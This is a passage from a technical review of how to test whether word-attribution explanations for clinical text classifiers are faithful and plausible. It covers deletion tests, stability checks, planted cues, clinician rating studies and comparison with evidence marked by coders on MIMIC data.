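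They still consider unnatural text a problem, but for a different reason. People expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data. Suppose a model is trained to classify single words, and the mask token never appears in its training data. Masking a word then compares the model's output for that word with its output for the mask token, which depends largely on how the developers set the model up and on chance. Two classifiers could agree on every real note and still produce different word lists because they started from different random seeds.

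A developer could also exploit the difference between real and masked text to hide a model's bias. Wood-Doughty and colleagues cite earlier work in which LIME gave harmless-looking explanations for models that behaved in racist or sexist ways. The trick relied on LIME's use of altered inputs. A deletion test also alters the input, so it might miss the bias too.

One solution is to include masked text in the training data. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training text with most of its words removed and the same label. This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 points across six datasets and made the models much more robust to missing words. But it has to be done during training, so it doesn't help with explanations of a classifier that a hospital already uses.

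*ICE* (2026) compares two ways of removing words from the input to an existing classifier. One deletes the words, and the other replaces them with words from other texts, leaving out any that suggest a label. It also calculates confidence intervals by resampling. With hospital notes, the replacements could come from other patients' notes. The filled-in text is still nonsense, but if a list beats random words under both methods, its success is less likely to be an effect of the gaps.

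Another approach is to retrain the classifier on altered text. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025) trained classifiers on full reports, on only the passages that people had marked as evidence of where a cancer began, and on the reports without those passages. This avoids testing a model on a kind of text it never saw in training, but a model retrained without the top words may learn to use others. Retraining therefore measures how much information the words contain, not whether the original classifier used them. Both scores also varied with the number of reports for each cancer site, so comparing them between common and rare diagnoses could mislead.

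Hase and colleagues also compared common methods with a random search on these scores, giving each method the same computing budget. Only their own search procedure consistently beat the random search, and the methods that didn't included LIME and integrated gradients. Their procedure looks directly for words that score well, which partly explains its success. Still, the result suggests checking whether LIME's list scores better than the best random set of words found in the time LIME takes to run.

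### Repeating, retraining and rewording

Stability tests check whether the list stays the same when it should. The simplest test runs the method twice on the same note and counts how many of the top ten words appear both times. This is useful for LIME and sampled Shapley values, but not for integrated gradients, which involves no sampling.

The next test is to retrain the classifier from another random seed. In the dementia study, "okay" had an average score of −0.52 across five seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.37. For "cookies" the average was 0.11 and the standard deviation 0.19, so even its direction was uncertain. These changes may reflect real differences between models, and a method that shows them can still be faithful to each model. But they make it unsafe to draw medical conclusions from a single model's list. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde also compared integrated gradients with SHAP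 on 20 prominent words, and the two methods agreed on the direction of only 11. The SHAP scores came from one seed and the integrated gradients scores from all five, which may explain some of the disagreement.

The third test is to reword the note. In *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022) replaced words in news articles and reviews with synonyms, choosing those that changed the attribution scores most without changing the predicted class. In one news item, swaps such as "places" for "location" lowered the model's confidence only from 0.99 to 0.97, but the correlation between the old and new attribution scores was −0.07.

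Ivankay, Rigotti and Frossard (2023), in *DARE*, adapted the test to medical text. They define fragility as the largest value, over all permitted rewordings, of

distance between the two sets of attribution scores ÷ distance between the two texts.

A language model trained on clinical notes suggests replacements that fit the context. The procedure tries them on the words most likely to affect the list and keeps those that change it most, provided the classifier still predicts the same labels. For a transformer that assigned billing codes to MIMIC-III discharge summaries, the similarity between the old and new scores was as follows (1 means identical in pattern, 0 unrelated):

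| Method | Similarity after rewording | After robust training |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| Plain gradients | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.00 | 0.00 |

DeepLIFT is related to DeepSHAP and traces differences from a baseline through the network. The classifier in the last column was trained on deliberately difficult rewordings, which helped only a little. A second training method worked much better on drug reviews and research abstracts, but the study has no results for it on MIMIC-III.

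These figures describe the worst case that a deliberate search could find. They don't show what happens when a different doctor writes the note, which random synonyms would test better. The replacements also don't have to be synonyms. In a drug review, the search changed "sexual dysfunction" to "nerve dysfunction". If a note's meaning changes, perhaps its word list should too, even if the billing codes stay the same. The test also allows the probabilities to change as long as the codes don't.

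Attention's high stability score isn't evidence that it is faithful, because a method that gave every word the same score would be perfectly stable but useless. Stability tests can therefore only identify unreliable lists.

### Planting a known cue

With real notes, nobody knows which words the model should have used. Researchers can get a known answer by planting a word that predicts the outcome. For example, they could insert an invented word, such as "zorvex", at random places in 90% of the training notes of patients who died and 10% of the notes of patients who survived. If 10% of patients die, half of the notes containing "zorvex" will belong to patients who died, so a good classifier should learn to use it.

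The first check after training is whether the model learned the cue. Adding "zorvex" to notes without it should raise the predicted risk. The edited notes resemble the training data, where the word appeared in many different places. The second check is whether "zorvex" ranks near the top of the list for those notes. If the word raises the risk by 0.3 but ranks fortieth, the attribution method has failed.

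This test requires one extra training run and producing the lists. Sushil and colleagues' artificial sepsis notes, described earlier, were a more elaborate version, using rules instead of a single word. The main weakness is that a strong, isolated cue is easy to find, so a method that passes may still miss weak signs spread over many words, or words that matter only in combination. Planting two interchangeable words, or a word that counts only when "no" doesn't come before it, makes the test harder. Because the test uses a specially trained model, it is better evidence about the method than about any list from the classifier in use.

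A related test needs no retraining. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) inserts random adjectives into a text. If an insertion changes the prediction, the explanation should mention the new word. If the prediction stays the same, the test gives no information. The study applies this test to explanations that a language model writes in sentences. An explanation that repeated the entire text would always pass, so *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale on the Faithfulness* (2025) also counts insertions that made no difference. It calculates the correlation between whether an inserted word changed the prediction and whether the explanation mentioned it.

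To test a ranked list, one could insert a hundred different words into a note, one at a time, and correlate each word's effect on the predicted probability with its attribution score. Inserting "afebrile" or "intubated" where a doctor might have written it keeps the text fairly natural. This tests the actual classifier, but only on words that weren't in the original note.

### Imitating the classifier with linear models

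The last test uses unaltered text. Wood-Doughty and colleagues recorded the probabilities that DR-CAML, a version of CAML that also learns from the official code descriptions, assigned to each code for MIMIC-III summaries. They then fitted 8,922 linear models, one per code, to predict the logarithm of those probabilities from a bag of words, without using the correct codes. The weights of each linear model provide a word list for its code, and one can measure how well the models imitate DR-CAML on new notes.

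For comparison, the researchers used logistic regression trained on the correct codes. Agreement with DR-CAML was as follows:

| Measure | Imitation models | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | 0.794 | −0.195 |
| Spearman rank correlation | 0.498 | 0.036 |
| Kendall rank correlation | 0.608 | −0.135 |
| AUC, averaged over codes | 0.980 | 0.734 |
| F-score, all codes pooled | 0.416 | 0.353 |

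The researchers call the imitation quite faithful. The AUC supports this, since the linear models nearly always gave higher scores to the notes to which DR-CAML assigned a code. But the Spearman correlation was 0.50, so the linear models only roughly reproduced the order of DR-CAML's outputs. The F-score is low partly because the researchers applied a cut-off of 0.5 to outputs that aren't proper probabilities. Logistic regression is also a weak baseline here, because its outputs tended to be lower where DR-CAML's were higher.

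Even if the two models' outputs match perfectly on real notes, the models could be using different words, because some words always occur together. With the template that always prints "norepinephrine (Levophed)", the network might respond only to "levophed" and the linear model only to "norepinephrine", and their outputs would still agree on every real note. Deleting "norepinephrine" would reveal the difference, because only the linear model's output would change. But the template could never produce the edited note, so this test again relies on unnatural text.

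A bag-of-words model also can't imitate how a classifier responds to word order, as in negation, so the imitation may be worst in the notes where an explanation would be most useful. Wood-Doughty and colleagues suggest checking that the two models agree on a particular prediction before using the bag-of-words model to explain it. This check takes almost no time and rules out some bad explanations, but it misses those where the models agree for different reasons.

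They also discuss an objection from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, who argues that if we can't be certain an explanation is faithful, we can't know whether to trust it or the model. They reply that no explanation of this kind is perfectly faithful, so it is better to measure how faithful each one is and decide whether that is enough for the purpose.

A hospital could instead discard the network and assign codes with the linear models, whose weights describe their own predictions exactly. Judged against the correct codes, the linear models had an average AUC of 0.901, almost the same as DR-CAML's 0.906. But only 48% of their eight highest-ranked codes for each patient were correct, compared with 70% of DR-CAML's. The hospital would have to decide whether an exact explanation is worth that many more wrong codes.

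## Asking clinicians to judge the words

Deletion tests and planted cues can show whether a list reflects the classifier, but not whether its words look like good reasons to a doctor. Researchers have asked clinicians in several ways, and each way answers a different question:

| What the clinicians do | What the result can establish |
|---|---|
| Rate passages that a method selected | Whether the passages look like good reasons for the prediction |
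| Rank words without seeing the model's list | Whether the model is most sensitive to the words that clinicians consider important |
| Compare kinds of explanation | Which kind they would like to use |
| Make decisions with and without the list | Whether the list improves the decisions |

### One physician and four methods

Mullenbach and colleagues had a physician compare CAML's attention with three other ways of selecting a passage. They randomly sampled 100 predicted codes for MIMIC-III discharge summaries. For each code, the physician saw its description and four snippets, one from each method, without the methods' names. Each snippet contained the method's top four words and the five words on either side. The physician selected every snippet that adequately explained the code and could mark the best ones as highly informative.

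Two of the other methods were a bag-of-words logistic regression and a convolutional network (CNN) without attention. The third involved no classifier. It searched the note for the four words most similar to the official description of the code, giving rare words more weight. The results out of 100 were:

| Method | Informative | Highly informative |
|---|---|---|
| Matching the code description | 48 | 20 |
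| CAML's attention | 46 | 22 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 18 |
| CNN without attention | 36 | 13 |

A text search that used nothing from CAML except the code therefore did as well as CAML's attention. The researchers point out that the search had an unfair advantage, because they left out cases where no part of the note resembled the code's description. These cases made up about 12% of the note-code pairs in the test set. If the search had failed on all of them, it would have scored about 42%. Even then, attention would have had at most a small lead, so a physician's approval of a passage is very weak evidence that the model used it.

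A clinician's disapproval is also weak evidence that an explanation is unfaithful. For "systolic heart failure, unspecified", CAML's attention picked out a passage about a leaking mitral valve. The physician didn't select that passage, but marked the logistic regression's snippet, which mentioned "systolic dysfunction", as highly informative. CAML may still have relied on the valve passage, since valve disease and heart failure often occur together. If so, the rejected snippet was faithful and would have exposed a poor reason for the prediction.

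The sample is also too small to rank the methods with confidence. Because the physician judged all four snippets for each code, a comparison of two methods depends on the codes where only one of them succeeded. Attention beat the CNN by ten codes. The published totals are consistent with attention alone succeeding on ten codes and the CNN alone on none, a difference very unlikely to be chance (p = 0.002). They are also consistent with a split of 20 to 10, which could easily be chance (p = 0.10).

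Some of the 100 codes were probably wrong, since on average only five or six of the eight codes CAML scored highest for each patient were correct. The results don't separate correct codes from wrong ones, so a snippet that convincingly supported a wrong code counted as a success.

### A classifier in place of the physician

Wood-Doughty and colleagues wanted to use the same ratings to assess the linear models they trained to imitate DR-CAML. The ratings they received no longer recorded which method had produced each snippet or which discharge summary it came from. They could identify the summary for 99 of the 100 codes. They then rebuilt the methods and credited each one with the rated snippet it weighted most. With this scoring, CAML rose from 46 to 54 and the CNN from 36 to 46, which put CAML ahead of description matching and the CNN ahead of logistic regression.

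The imitation models selected new snippets that no physician had rated, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict the physician's verdict. Its accuracy was 67.2% when its training data included verdicts on other snippets for the same code, but fell to 60.6% when the researchers held out all the snippets for a code. The physician had found about 42% of snippets informative, so always answering "uninformative" would have been right about 58% of the time.

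The stand-in classifier also failed to reproduce the physician's ranking of the original methods:

| Method | Physician | Stand-in, one snippet held out | Stand-in, whole code held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the code description | 48 | 40 | 41 |
| CAML's attention | 46 | 43 | 47 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 49 | 47 |
| CNN without attention | 36 | 47 | 51 |

The physician's favourite method came last in both tests, and the physician's least favourite came first or second. Errors in matching snippets to methods may explain some of this disagreement.

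On the new snippets, the stand-in rated the imitation models' choice informative for 65 of 99 codes, compared with 48 for DR-CAML. A significance test gave p < 0.01, but it treated the stand-in's verdicts as the physician's. To allow for the stand-in's uncertainty, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of verdicts from its predicted probabilities, so a snippet with a probability of 0.55 counted as informative in about 55% of the sets. The 95% intervals for the number of informative snippets were 39 to 59 for the imitation models and 34 to 52 for DR-CAML.

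The score of 65 lies outside its own interval. Nearly all the stand-in's probabilities were between 0.24 and 0.61, so many of its positive predictions were close to the cutoff, and a random draw often reversed them. Wood-Doughty and colleagues conclude that the imitation models' explanations are at least as plausible as DR-CAML's. That may be true, but the stand-in can't establish it, because it was inaccurate on the methods the physician had rated.

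### Two clinicians and a random control

Stremmel and colleagues collected new ratings for their Masked Sampling Procedure, which ranks blocks of ten tokens. Two clinicians independently judged 1,200 blocks, each paired with a diagnosis, as informative or uninformative for making that diagnosis. A third of the blocks came from the procedure, a third from the older Sampling and Occlusion method and a third from random selection. The clinicians didn't know which were which. The numbers of informative blocks, out of 400 for each source, were:

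| Source of the blocks | Clinician 1 | Clinician 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Masked Sampling Procedure | 72 (18.0%) | 75 (18.8%) |
| Sampling and Occlusion | 41 (10.3%) | 45 (11.3%) |
| Random selection | 7 (1.8%) | 10 (2.5%) |

The clinicians agreed on 96% of the blocks. That figure is less impressive than it looks, because they both rejected most blocks and would often have agreed by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

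kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

One clinician marked 10% of all the blocks as informative and the other about 11%. Two people marking blocks at random at those rates would agree 81% of the time. The published kappa, which corrects for this chance agreement, is 0.78, so the clinicians applied much the same standard.

The random blocks also help address the worry that an expert can find a connection between almost any text and a diagnosis. In an earlier, separate review, clinicians accepted "albuterol and ipra prn his acidosis slowly improved as did" as evidence of acute respiratory failure. They reasoned that albuterol and ipratropium treat chronic lung disease, which often leads to respiratory failure, and that acidosis is a sign of poor breathing. If the raters in the main study had been that inventive with every block, they would have accepted far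 more than 2% of the random ones.

Random text is a weak baseline, though. Many of the informative blocks in the earlier review contained the name of the diagnosis or a synonym, and a search for the code description would have found some of those. Without that search as a control, the study can't show how much the classifier added.

Two features of the design may also have favoured the new procedure. The researchers ran it on 20 discharge summaries and the older method on 20 others, so one set of notes may have contained clearer evidence. Running both on the same 20 would have taken no more computing time. They chose the new procedure's masking probability of 0.1 by asking a clinical reviewer to compare the results of several settings, but for the older method they used a recommended setting for how much surrounding text to vary.

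The new procedure may have represented the model accurately even though more than 80% of its blocks were uninformative. The clinicians rated blocks from the top five for each code, and a note may contain only one or two passages that support that code. The study also used only codes that the patients had, so the clinicians never saw the reasons for a false alarm.

The researchers expected a clinician to judge about 200 blocks an hour, so rating the imitation models' 99 snippets would have taken about half an hour.

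### Ranking words without seeing the model's list

Cao, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Language Model Classifier Aligns Better with Physician Word Sensitivity than XGBoost*, asked three clinicians to judge words on their own. The researchers took professional advice in choosing the 49 words. Each clinician scored every word from 1 to 5 for its importance in predicting readmission within 30 days, and the researchers combined the scores into one ranking. "Chemotherapy" came first and "hypoglycemia" second, while "tablet", "mg" and "patient" were among ten words tied for last.

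To rank the same words for a classifier, the researchers replaced the first mention of a word in a note and measured the change in the predicted probability p:

sensitivity of a word = average of |p(original note) − p(note with the word replaced)|

The average covers 15 replacements for the word in every test note that contains it. Five are random words, five are very common words, and five are words that a language model rates as likely in that place. Suppose a note has a predicted risk of 0.20, and three replacements for "dementia" change it to 0.14, 0.19 and 0.22. The absolute changes are 0.06, 0.01 and 0.02, so the average is 0.03. Like a squared gradient, the score doesn't show whether the word raises or lowers the predicted risk.

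The researchers first tried replacing every mention, but frequent words then ranked higher in both models. Replacing only the first mention reduces this problem, but if a note mentions a tumour ten times, nine mentions remain, so the score may understate how much the model relies on the word.

The study compared BioClinicalBERT, a transformer pretrained on medical text, with XGBoost, a tree ensemble that here used TF-IDF values. Both classifiers were trained on MIMIC-III discharge notes and also tested, without retraining, on notes from NYU Langone Health in New York.

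| Measure | BioClinicalBERT | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman correlation with the clinicians' ranking | 0.58 | 0.13 |
| AUC on MIMIC-III | 0.700 | 0.715 |
| AUC at NYU Langone | 0.633 | 0.605 |
| Fall in AUC | 0.067 | 0.110 |

XGBoost was slightly better on MIMIC-III, although its ranking had little in common with the clinicians'. It ranked "increase" 4th and "prescribed" 7th, but "pancreatic" 35th and "tumor" 40th. Cao and colleagues suggest that XGBoost relied on spurious features, which happen to predict readmission in one dataset but may not in others.

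The published ranks suggest that BioClinicalBERT's higher correlation reflects more than the separation of diseases from filler such as "tablet". Among the 25 words that the clinicians ranked highest, nearly all of them clinical terms, the correlation is still about 0.55. It falls to about 0.16 among the other 24.

XGBoost's low correlation is harder to interpret. In a published comparison of 11 words, replacing "blood", which ranked second, changed the model's predicted probability by an average of 0.0005, and replacing "father", which ranked ninth, changed it by 0.0002. Such small differences could easily change if the model were retrained, so the ranking may be mostly noise. Removing one of several mentions of a word will also often leave a tree ensemble's output unchanged, because the word's value doesn't cross any of the trees' thresholds.

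A word that clinicians rank low may still be a good predictor. XGBoost ranked "expired" first, while the clinicians put it in joint 16th place. A patient who died in hospital can't be readmitted, and the researchers' description of the data doesn't mention excluding such patients. If they were included, "expired" was an excellent predictor that a patient would not be readmitted. The mistake would be including those patients, and the word's high rank would have helped a developer find it.

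Cao and colleagues consider the New York results partial support for using agreement with clinicians as a measure of robustness, but two models are too few to establish this. Even if agreement had nothing to do with robustness, the model with more agreement would have the smaller fall in AUC half the time. The two models also differ in many other ways. BioClinicalBERT had already been trained on a large amount of medical text, which could by itself explain both its closer agreement with clinicians and its smaller fall. XGBoost had learned its vocabulary from MIMIC-III, which covers intensive care, so that vocabulary may have been a poor fit for the New York notes, which came from all departments.

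A better test would be to train perhaps 20 versions of the same kind of model, with different settings and training samples, and check whether the versions whose word rankings are closest to the clinicians' lose the least accuracy at another hospital. It would also need each clinician's separate ranking, to show how much the clinicians agree. For example, if any two clinicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.6, a fourth clinician's ranking would correlate at about 0.70 with the combined ranking of the other three. BioClinicalBERT's correlation of 0.58 would then be somewhat lower than a human rater's.

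### Can a plausible list mislead?

Clinicians may approve of a list that doesn't help them. In one survey, 32 practising clinicians gave their views on four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from intensive care admission notes: LIME, passages highlighted by attention, similar past patients, and reasons written by a language model. The researchers used the answers to recommend when each kind is appropriate. A survey like this can help designers make a screen that doctors are willing to read, but it can't show which explanation is accurate. Clinicians could like a language model's fluent reasons even if those reasons had nothing to do with the classifier's calculations.

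*From chronic kidney disease classification to genuine early prediction* (2026), a systematic review of AI for kidney disease, found that none of the included studies that used SHAP, LIME or similar methods had thoroughly validated the explanations with clinicians. The studies generally didn't test whether the explanations changed decisions or improved their accuracy.

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that current explanation methods are unlikely to produce justified trust, transparency or less bias in decisions about individual patients. They recommend validating the model thoroughly, both at the hospital where it was developed and elsewhere, and warn against requiring explanations for clinical use. Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, summarise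 their concern as that users often can't tell whether an explanation is sensible for a particular patient and fall back on intuition. The legal and ethics scholar Boris Babic and colleagues make a related argument, described in HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*, that explanations give people "ersatz understanding", in which they believe they understand the model better but don't.

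The danger is greatest when the prediction is wrong. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a 2020 talk by Ghassemi, says that explanations could lead doctors to rely too much on mistaken recommendations. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) cites experimental evidence that explanations may make wrong predictions harder to recognise. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, warns that a persuasive explanation can increase trust without helping clinicians tell correct output from incorrect.

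This could happen with word lists. In the maternity incident reports described earlier, LIME highlighted at least one relevant word in 15 of the classifier's 31 errors, so the lists could have made those wrong answers look reasonable.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the objection about individual patients applies mainly to images. A highlighted pixel means nothing by itself, so a doctor who sees a kidney in the highlighted area can't know whether the model recognised a kidney too. An entry in a health record, such as a glucose value, has a clear meaning, so a doctor can judge whether it is a sensible reason for the model's prediction.

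Words are easier to interpret than pixels but harder than glucose values. "Levophed" has a clear meaning, but a model may respond to "cosigned" because it identifies a type of note, or to "fever" without taking account of the "no" before it. A reader who knows what a word means in its sentence may not know what the model learned from it. The reply therefore works better for a list of medical concepts marked as present or absent than for a list of single words.

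Their other replies are more convincing. Many researchers misuse p-values, but that is a reason to train them better rather than to give up significance tests. Hospitals can also both explain a model and validate it. An explanation can reveal an implausible model before anyone spends money on a clinical trial, as a list headed by "autopsy" would. This supports giving word lists to developers, who can follow up a suspicious word with further tests. It is a weaker argument for showing them to a doctor who has a minute to decide about one patient.

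Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an explanation can be useful even if it doesn't reproduce the model's exact reasoning. It may help clinicians to understand how the model behaves, to justify their decisions and to be more accurate when they work with it. The point about accuracy can be tested directly, but the result depends heavily on how many wrong predictions the test includes. Suppose a word list has the following effect (the numbers are invented):

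| | Without the list | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors accept a correct prediction | 80% | 90% |
| Doctors accept a wrong prediction | 40% | 60% |

The word list makes doctors trust the model more, whether it is right or wrong. With the list, the number of good decisions (accepting a correct prediction or rejecting a wrong one) rises from 76 to 80 if 20 of 100 predictions are wrong, but falls from 70 to 65 if 50 are wrong. A study that included only correct predictions would find only the benefit, so researchers should report results for correct and wrong predictions separately.

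### A sound protocol

A rating study should first fix the settings of every method, then run all of them on the same notes and predictions. For each prediction, clinicians might judge four passages of equal length: two from the attribution methods being compared, one found by searching the note for words in the label's description, and one chosen at random from the note. Ratings of the random passage show how generous the raters are. Ratings of the search result show how well one can do without the model. If an attribution method doesn't beat the search, access to the classifier hasn't made its passages any more plausible. A forecast of death has no official description to search for, but a fixed list of terms for severe illness could be used instead.

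Researchers should present the passages in random order and without the names of the methods. At least two clinicians, preferably more, should rate every passage independently, and the researchers should publish kappa and the number of passages each clinician accepted.

Perhaps half of the predictions shown to raters should be wrong, even if the classifier is usually right, so that there are enough errors to analyse. The raters shouldn't know which predictions are wrong. A high rate of approval for the words behind wrong predictions is a warning that the method finds convincing support for false conclusions.

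Detecting a difference like the ten points between CAML and the CNN takes more than 100 cases. If one method succeeds and the other fails on 30% of the predictions, a study needs about 230 predictions to have an 80% chance of finding such a difference. Each clinician would then rate 920 passages, four per prediction, which takes between four and five hours at 200 an hour. If several predictions come from the same note, their ratings are not independent, so the study needs more predictions, and the analysis should resample whole notes to calculate confidence intervals.

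These ratings measure only plausibility, so the researchers should also run a deletion test on the same passages. A passage that clinicians rate highly but that has no effect on the prediction shouldn't be shown to doctors as the model's reason. If the list is meant for use in patient care, a second study should randomly assign clinicians to see predictions with or without it and record how often they accept correct predictions and how often they accept wrong ones.

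Every stored rating should include the note, the method, the prediction and the correct label. With those records, Wood-Doughty and colleagues wouldn't have had to guess which method had produced which snippet.

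## Comparing the list with evidence marked by medical coders

A physician's ratings cover only the passages the physician saw, so each new attribution method needs new ratings. Evidence marked by medical coders can be reused, because once they have marked the text that justifies each billing code, a program can compare any method's top words with those marks. The coders never see the classifier, so the comparison measures plausibility rather than faithfulness.

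### From scores to overlap

An attribution method gives every word a score, but a coder either marks a word or doesn't. A threshold turns the scores into a selection. Suppose a coder marked "acute systolic heart failure" and three words score above the threshold: "heart", "failure" and "lasix". (Lasix is a brand of furosemide, a drug that removes excess fluid.) Then

precision = selected words that are marked ÷ all selected words = 2/3

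recall = marked words that are selected ÷ all marked words = 2/4 = 1/2

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall) = 0.57

F1 is the F-score used in earlier sections. Exact match requires a selected passage to start and end where the marked one does, so here it is 0. Intersection over union divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either, which gives 2/5, or 0.4.

The threshold can matter as much as the ranking. Say the scores are 0.30 for "failure", 0.25 for "heart", 0.12 for "lasix", 0.08 for "systolic" and 0.06 for "acute", with everything else lower:

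| Words selected | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Top 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| Top 5 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.89 |
| Top 200 | 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

With five words selected, the marked phrase is also an exact match. With 200, the selection probably includes the word just before "acute", so the phrase no longer matches exactly. Researchers therefore usually choose the threshold on one set of marked notes and report results on another.

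These measures also compare positions. If the note mentions heart failure twice, and the method selects the mention that the coder didn't mark, it scores zero. Position-independent versions compare only the wording, which solves this problem but can give credit for a word used in another sense, such as "hr" meaning "hour" when the coder marked "hr" meaning "heart rate".

### MDACE

That example comes from *MDACE* (Cheng, Jafari and colleagues, 2023), the first public collection of evidence marked for billing codes. Four professional coders marked records from MIMIC-III. Two of them specialised in hospital billing and two in billing for doctors' services.

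| | Hospital team | Doctors' services team |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital stays | 302 | 52 |
| Notes | 604 | 588 |
| Different codes | 918 | 652 |
| Marked passages | 3,934 | 5,563 |
| Instruction | Mark enough evidence for each code | Mark all the evidence |

The marked passages average about two tokens. Coders normally stop looking once they have enough support for a code, and the hospital team did the same to save time. Most later studies use this team's discharge summaries, so a method loses precision when it finds a second, equally good mention that the team left unmarked.

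To measure agreement, the two coders in each team separately marked the same three records. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.53 for the hospital team and 0.24 for the other. The coders then discussed their differences, a supervisor settled those they couldn't resolve, and alpha rose to 0.97 and 0.96. The first figures are a better guide to how far two coders working alone would match, because the later ones reflect discussion. Some of the early disagreement came from marking the same evidence in different places, some from optional codes for symptoms and causes of injury, and some from one coder's inexperience.

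The coders assigned codes from scratch, and the hospital team's codes included only 45% of those originally recorded for the same stays. More than 37% of the stays lacked operative notes. Coding rules had probably changed too, so the explanations of a classifier trained on the original codes are tested on codes assigned under somewhat different rules. Li and colleagues measured the effect on PLM-ICD, a transformer with a separate set of attention weights for each code. Of its eight highest-ranked codes per stay, 78% were correct according to the original records but only 55% according to MDACE.

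Cheng and colleagues also trained a convolutional network's attention to match the marks, using 181 hospital stays. Token F1 rose from 0.362 to 0.430, and exact-match F1 from 0.253 to 0.278. In a sample of 50 pieces of evidence, the trained model exactly matched 30 of the 33 single-word passages but only 3 of the 17 longer ones. For "peptic ulcer disease", it selected "peptic".

### Matching the marks without training on them

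Marking evidence is expensive, and each new code system needs new marks. Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024), in *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, looked for a method that does as well without training on them. Their method, AttInGrad, multiplies two scores for each token:

score = attention weight × ‖embedding × gradient‖

The double bars mean the square root of the sum of squares over the embedding's entries, so the score is never negative. A token ranks high only if both factors are large enough. With invented numbers, a bracket with an attention weight of 0.40 and a gradient term of 0.02 scores 0.008, while "pneumonia" with 0.20 and 0.30 scores 0.06.

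They also tried three kinds of training meant to make the model less sensitive to irrelevant words. One penalises large gradients. Another trains the model to predict the right codes even when small disturbances, chosen to make it fail, are added to the embeddings. The third, token masking, hides about 90% of the tokens and trains the model to give nearly the same output as it gives for the full text.

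All the models were versions of PLM-ICD, trained from ten random seeds each and tested on 61 MDACE discharge summaries. The table shows average results:

| Training | Method | Token F1 | Recall of top 5 tokens | No token above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Attention | 0.366 | 40.3% | 21.1% |
| On marked evidence | Attention | 0.422 | 45.3% | 13.5% |
| Ordinary | AttInGrad | 0.415 | 44.9% | 3.0% |
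| Token masking | AttInGrad | 0.419 | 45.5% | 2.8% |
| On marked evidence | AttInGrad | 0.430 | 46.6% | 1.2% |

AttInGrad with token masking therefore did about as well as attention trained on marked evidence, and it did better on deletion tests. But nearly all of the improvement came from AttInGrad. Token masking raised AttInGrad's F1 from 0.415 to 0.419, a gain much smaller than the variation between seeds, and training on disturbed embeddings lowered it to 0.393.

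The method also uses some marked evidence, because the researchers chose the threshold using 60 marked summaries. But the recall of the top five tokens needs no threshold and leads to the same conclusion.

Much of AttInGrad's advantage over attention comes from ranking punctuation and similar tokens lower. These made up 32.2% of the test notes but only 5.8% of the marked evidence, and attention often ranked them high. Setting their scores to zero raised attention's F1 from 0.365 to 0.402 and AttInGrad's from 0.415 to 0.424, which cut the gap from 0.050 to 0.022. Edin and colleagues suggest that the model may store information about nearby words at these positions. If so, the filter makes the list match the marked evidence better but hides some of the positions the model uses.

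Training on marked evidence may also have improved the attention weights more than the evidence the model relies on. If the model had learned to rely on better evidence, other attribution methods should have improved too. But when the researchers ranked tokens by gradient × embedding alone, F1 was 0.320 with this training and 0.316 without it.

### Why two studies from 2025 disagree

Beckh, Studeny and colleagues (2025), in *The Anatomy of Evidence*, found a high overlap between models' evidence and coders' marks. Li and colleagues concluded that coding models' rationales do not align with human explanations. Their tests differed in almost every respect:

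| | Beckh and colleagues | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notes | 61 MDACE summaries | MIMIC-IV summaries with new marks |
| What annotators marked | Enough evidence, about 2 tokens per passage | All support, about 5 tokens per passage |
| Method | AttInGrad | Attention |
| Selection | Tuned threshold | 200 tokens per code |
| Main result | At least one correct token in about 80% of cases | Exact-match F1 of 0.001 to 0.007 |

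The 80% figure is for Beckh and colleagues' best model, which was trained on marked evidence. They argue that directing a coder to the right part of the note is often enough, so they also count near misses. In a "proximate" match, every marked passage has at least one selected token, and any extra tokens are within ten tokens of the marks. "Heart", "failure" and "lasix" would qualify if "lasix" were within that distance. Exact matches were much rarer.

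The choice of measure explains much of the disagreement. On MDACE, models that find at least one correct token in most cases have a token F1 of about 0.4, and in Cheng and colleagues' tests exact-match F1 was below 0.3. Human annotators also agree poorly on exact matches. When a second annotator marked some of the codes in 13 of Li and colleagues' notes, the two annotators' exact-match F1 was 0.316, compared with 0.533 for tokens.

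Selecting 200 tokens per code lowers the scores further. The annotators marked about 14 tokens per code, so even a perfect ranking would have 7% precision, 100% recall and an F1 of 0.13. PLM-ICD's token F1 was 0.043, about a third of that maximum. In another test, on only the 50 most common codes, cutting the selection from 200 tokens to 50 raised F1 from 0.028 to 0.095.

A poor threshold can't explain the whole difference, however, because selecting more tokens should raise recall. PLM-ICD's 200 tokens contained 32% of the marked ones, while the top five tokens by attention from nearly the same kind of model contained 40% on MDACE. Selecting 200 tokens at random would have found about 12%, so PLM-ICD's attention was still informative.

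Part of the gap may come from the annotations, since Li and colleagues' annotators also marked drugs, indirect evidence and whole sentences. Results also vary between training runs. When Cheng and colleagues trained CAML from three seeds, one model was far better than the others at finding evidence. Li and colleagues used a single seed for each model. Testing AttInGrad with a tuned threshold on their notes would show how much of the gap remains.

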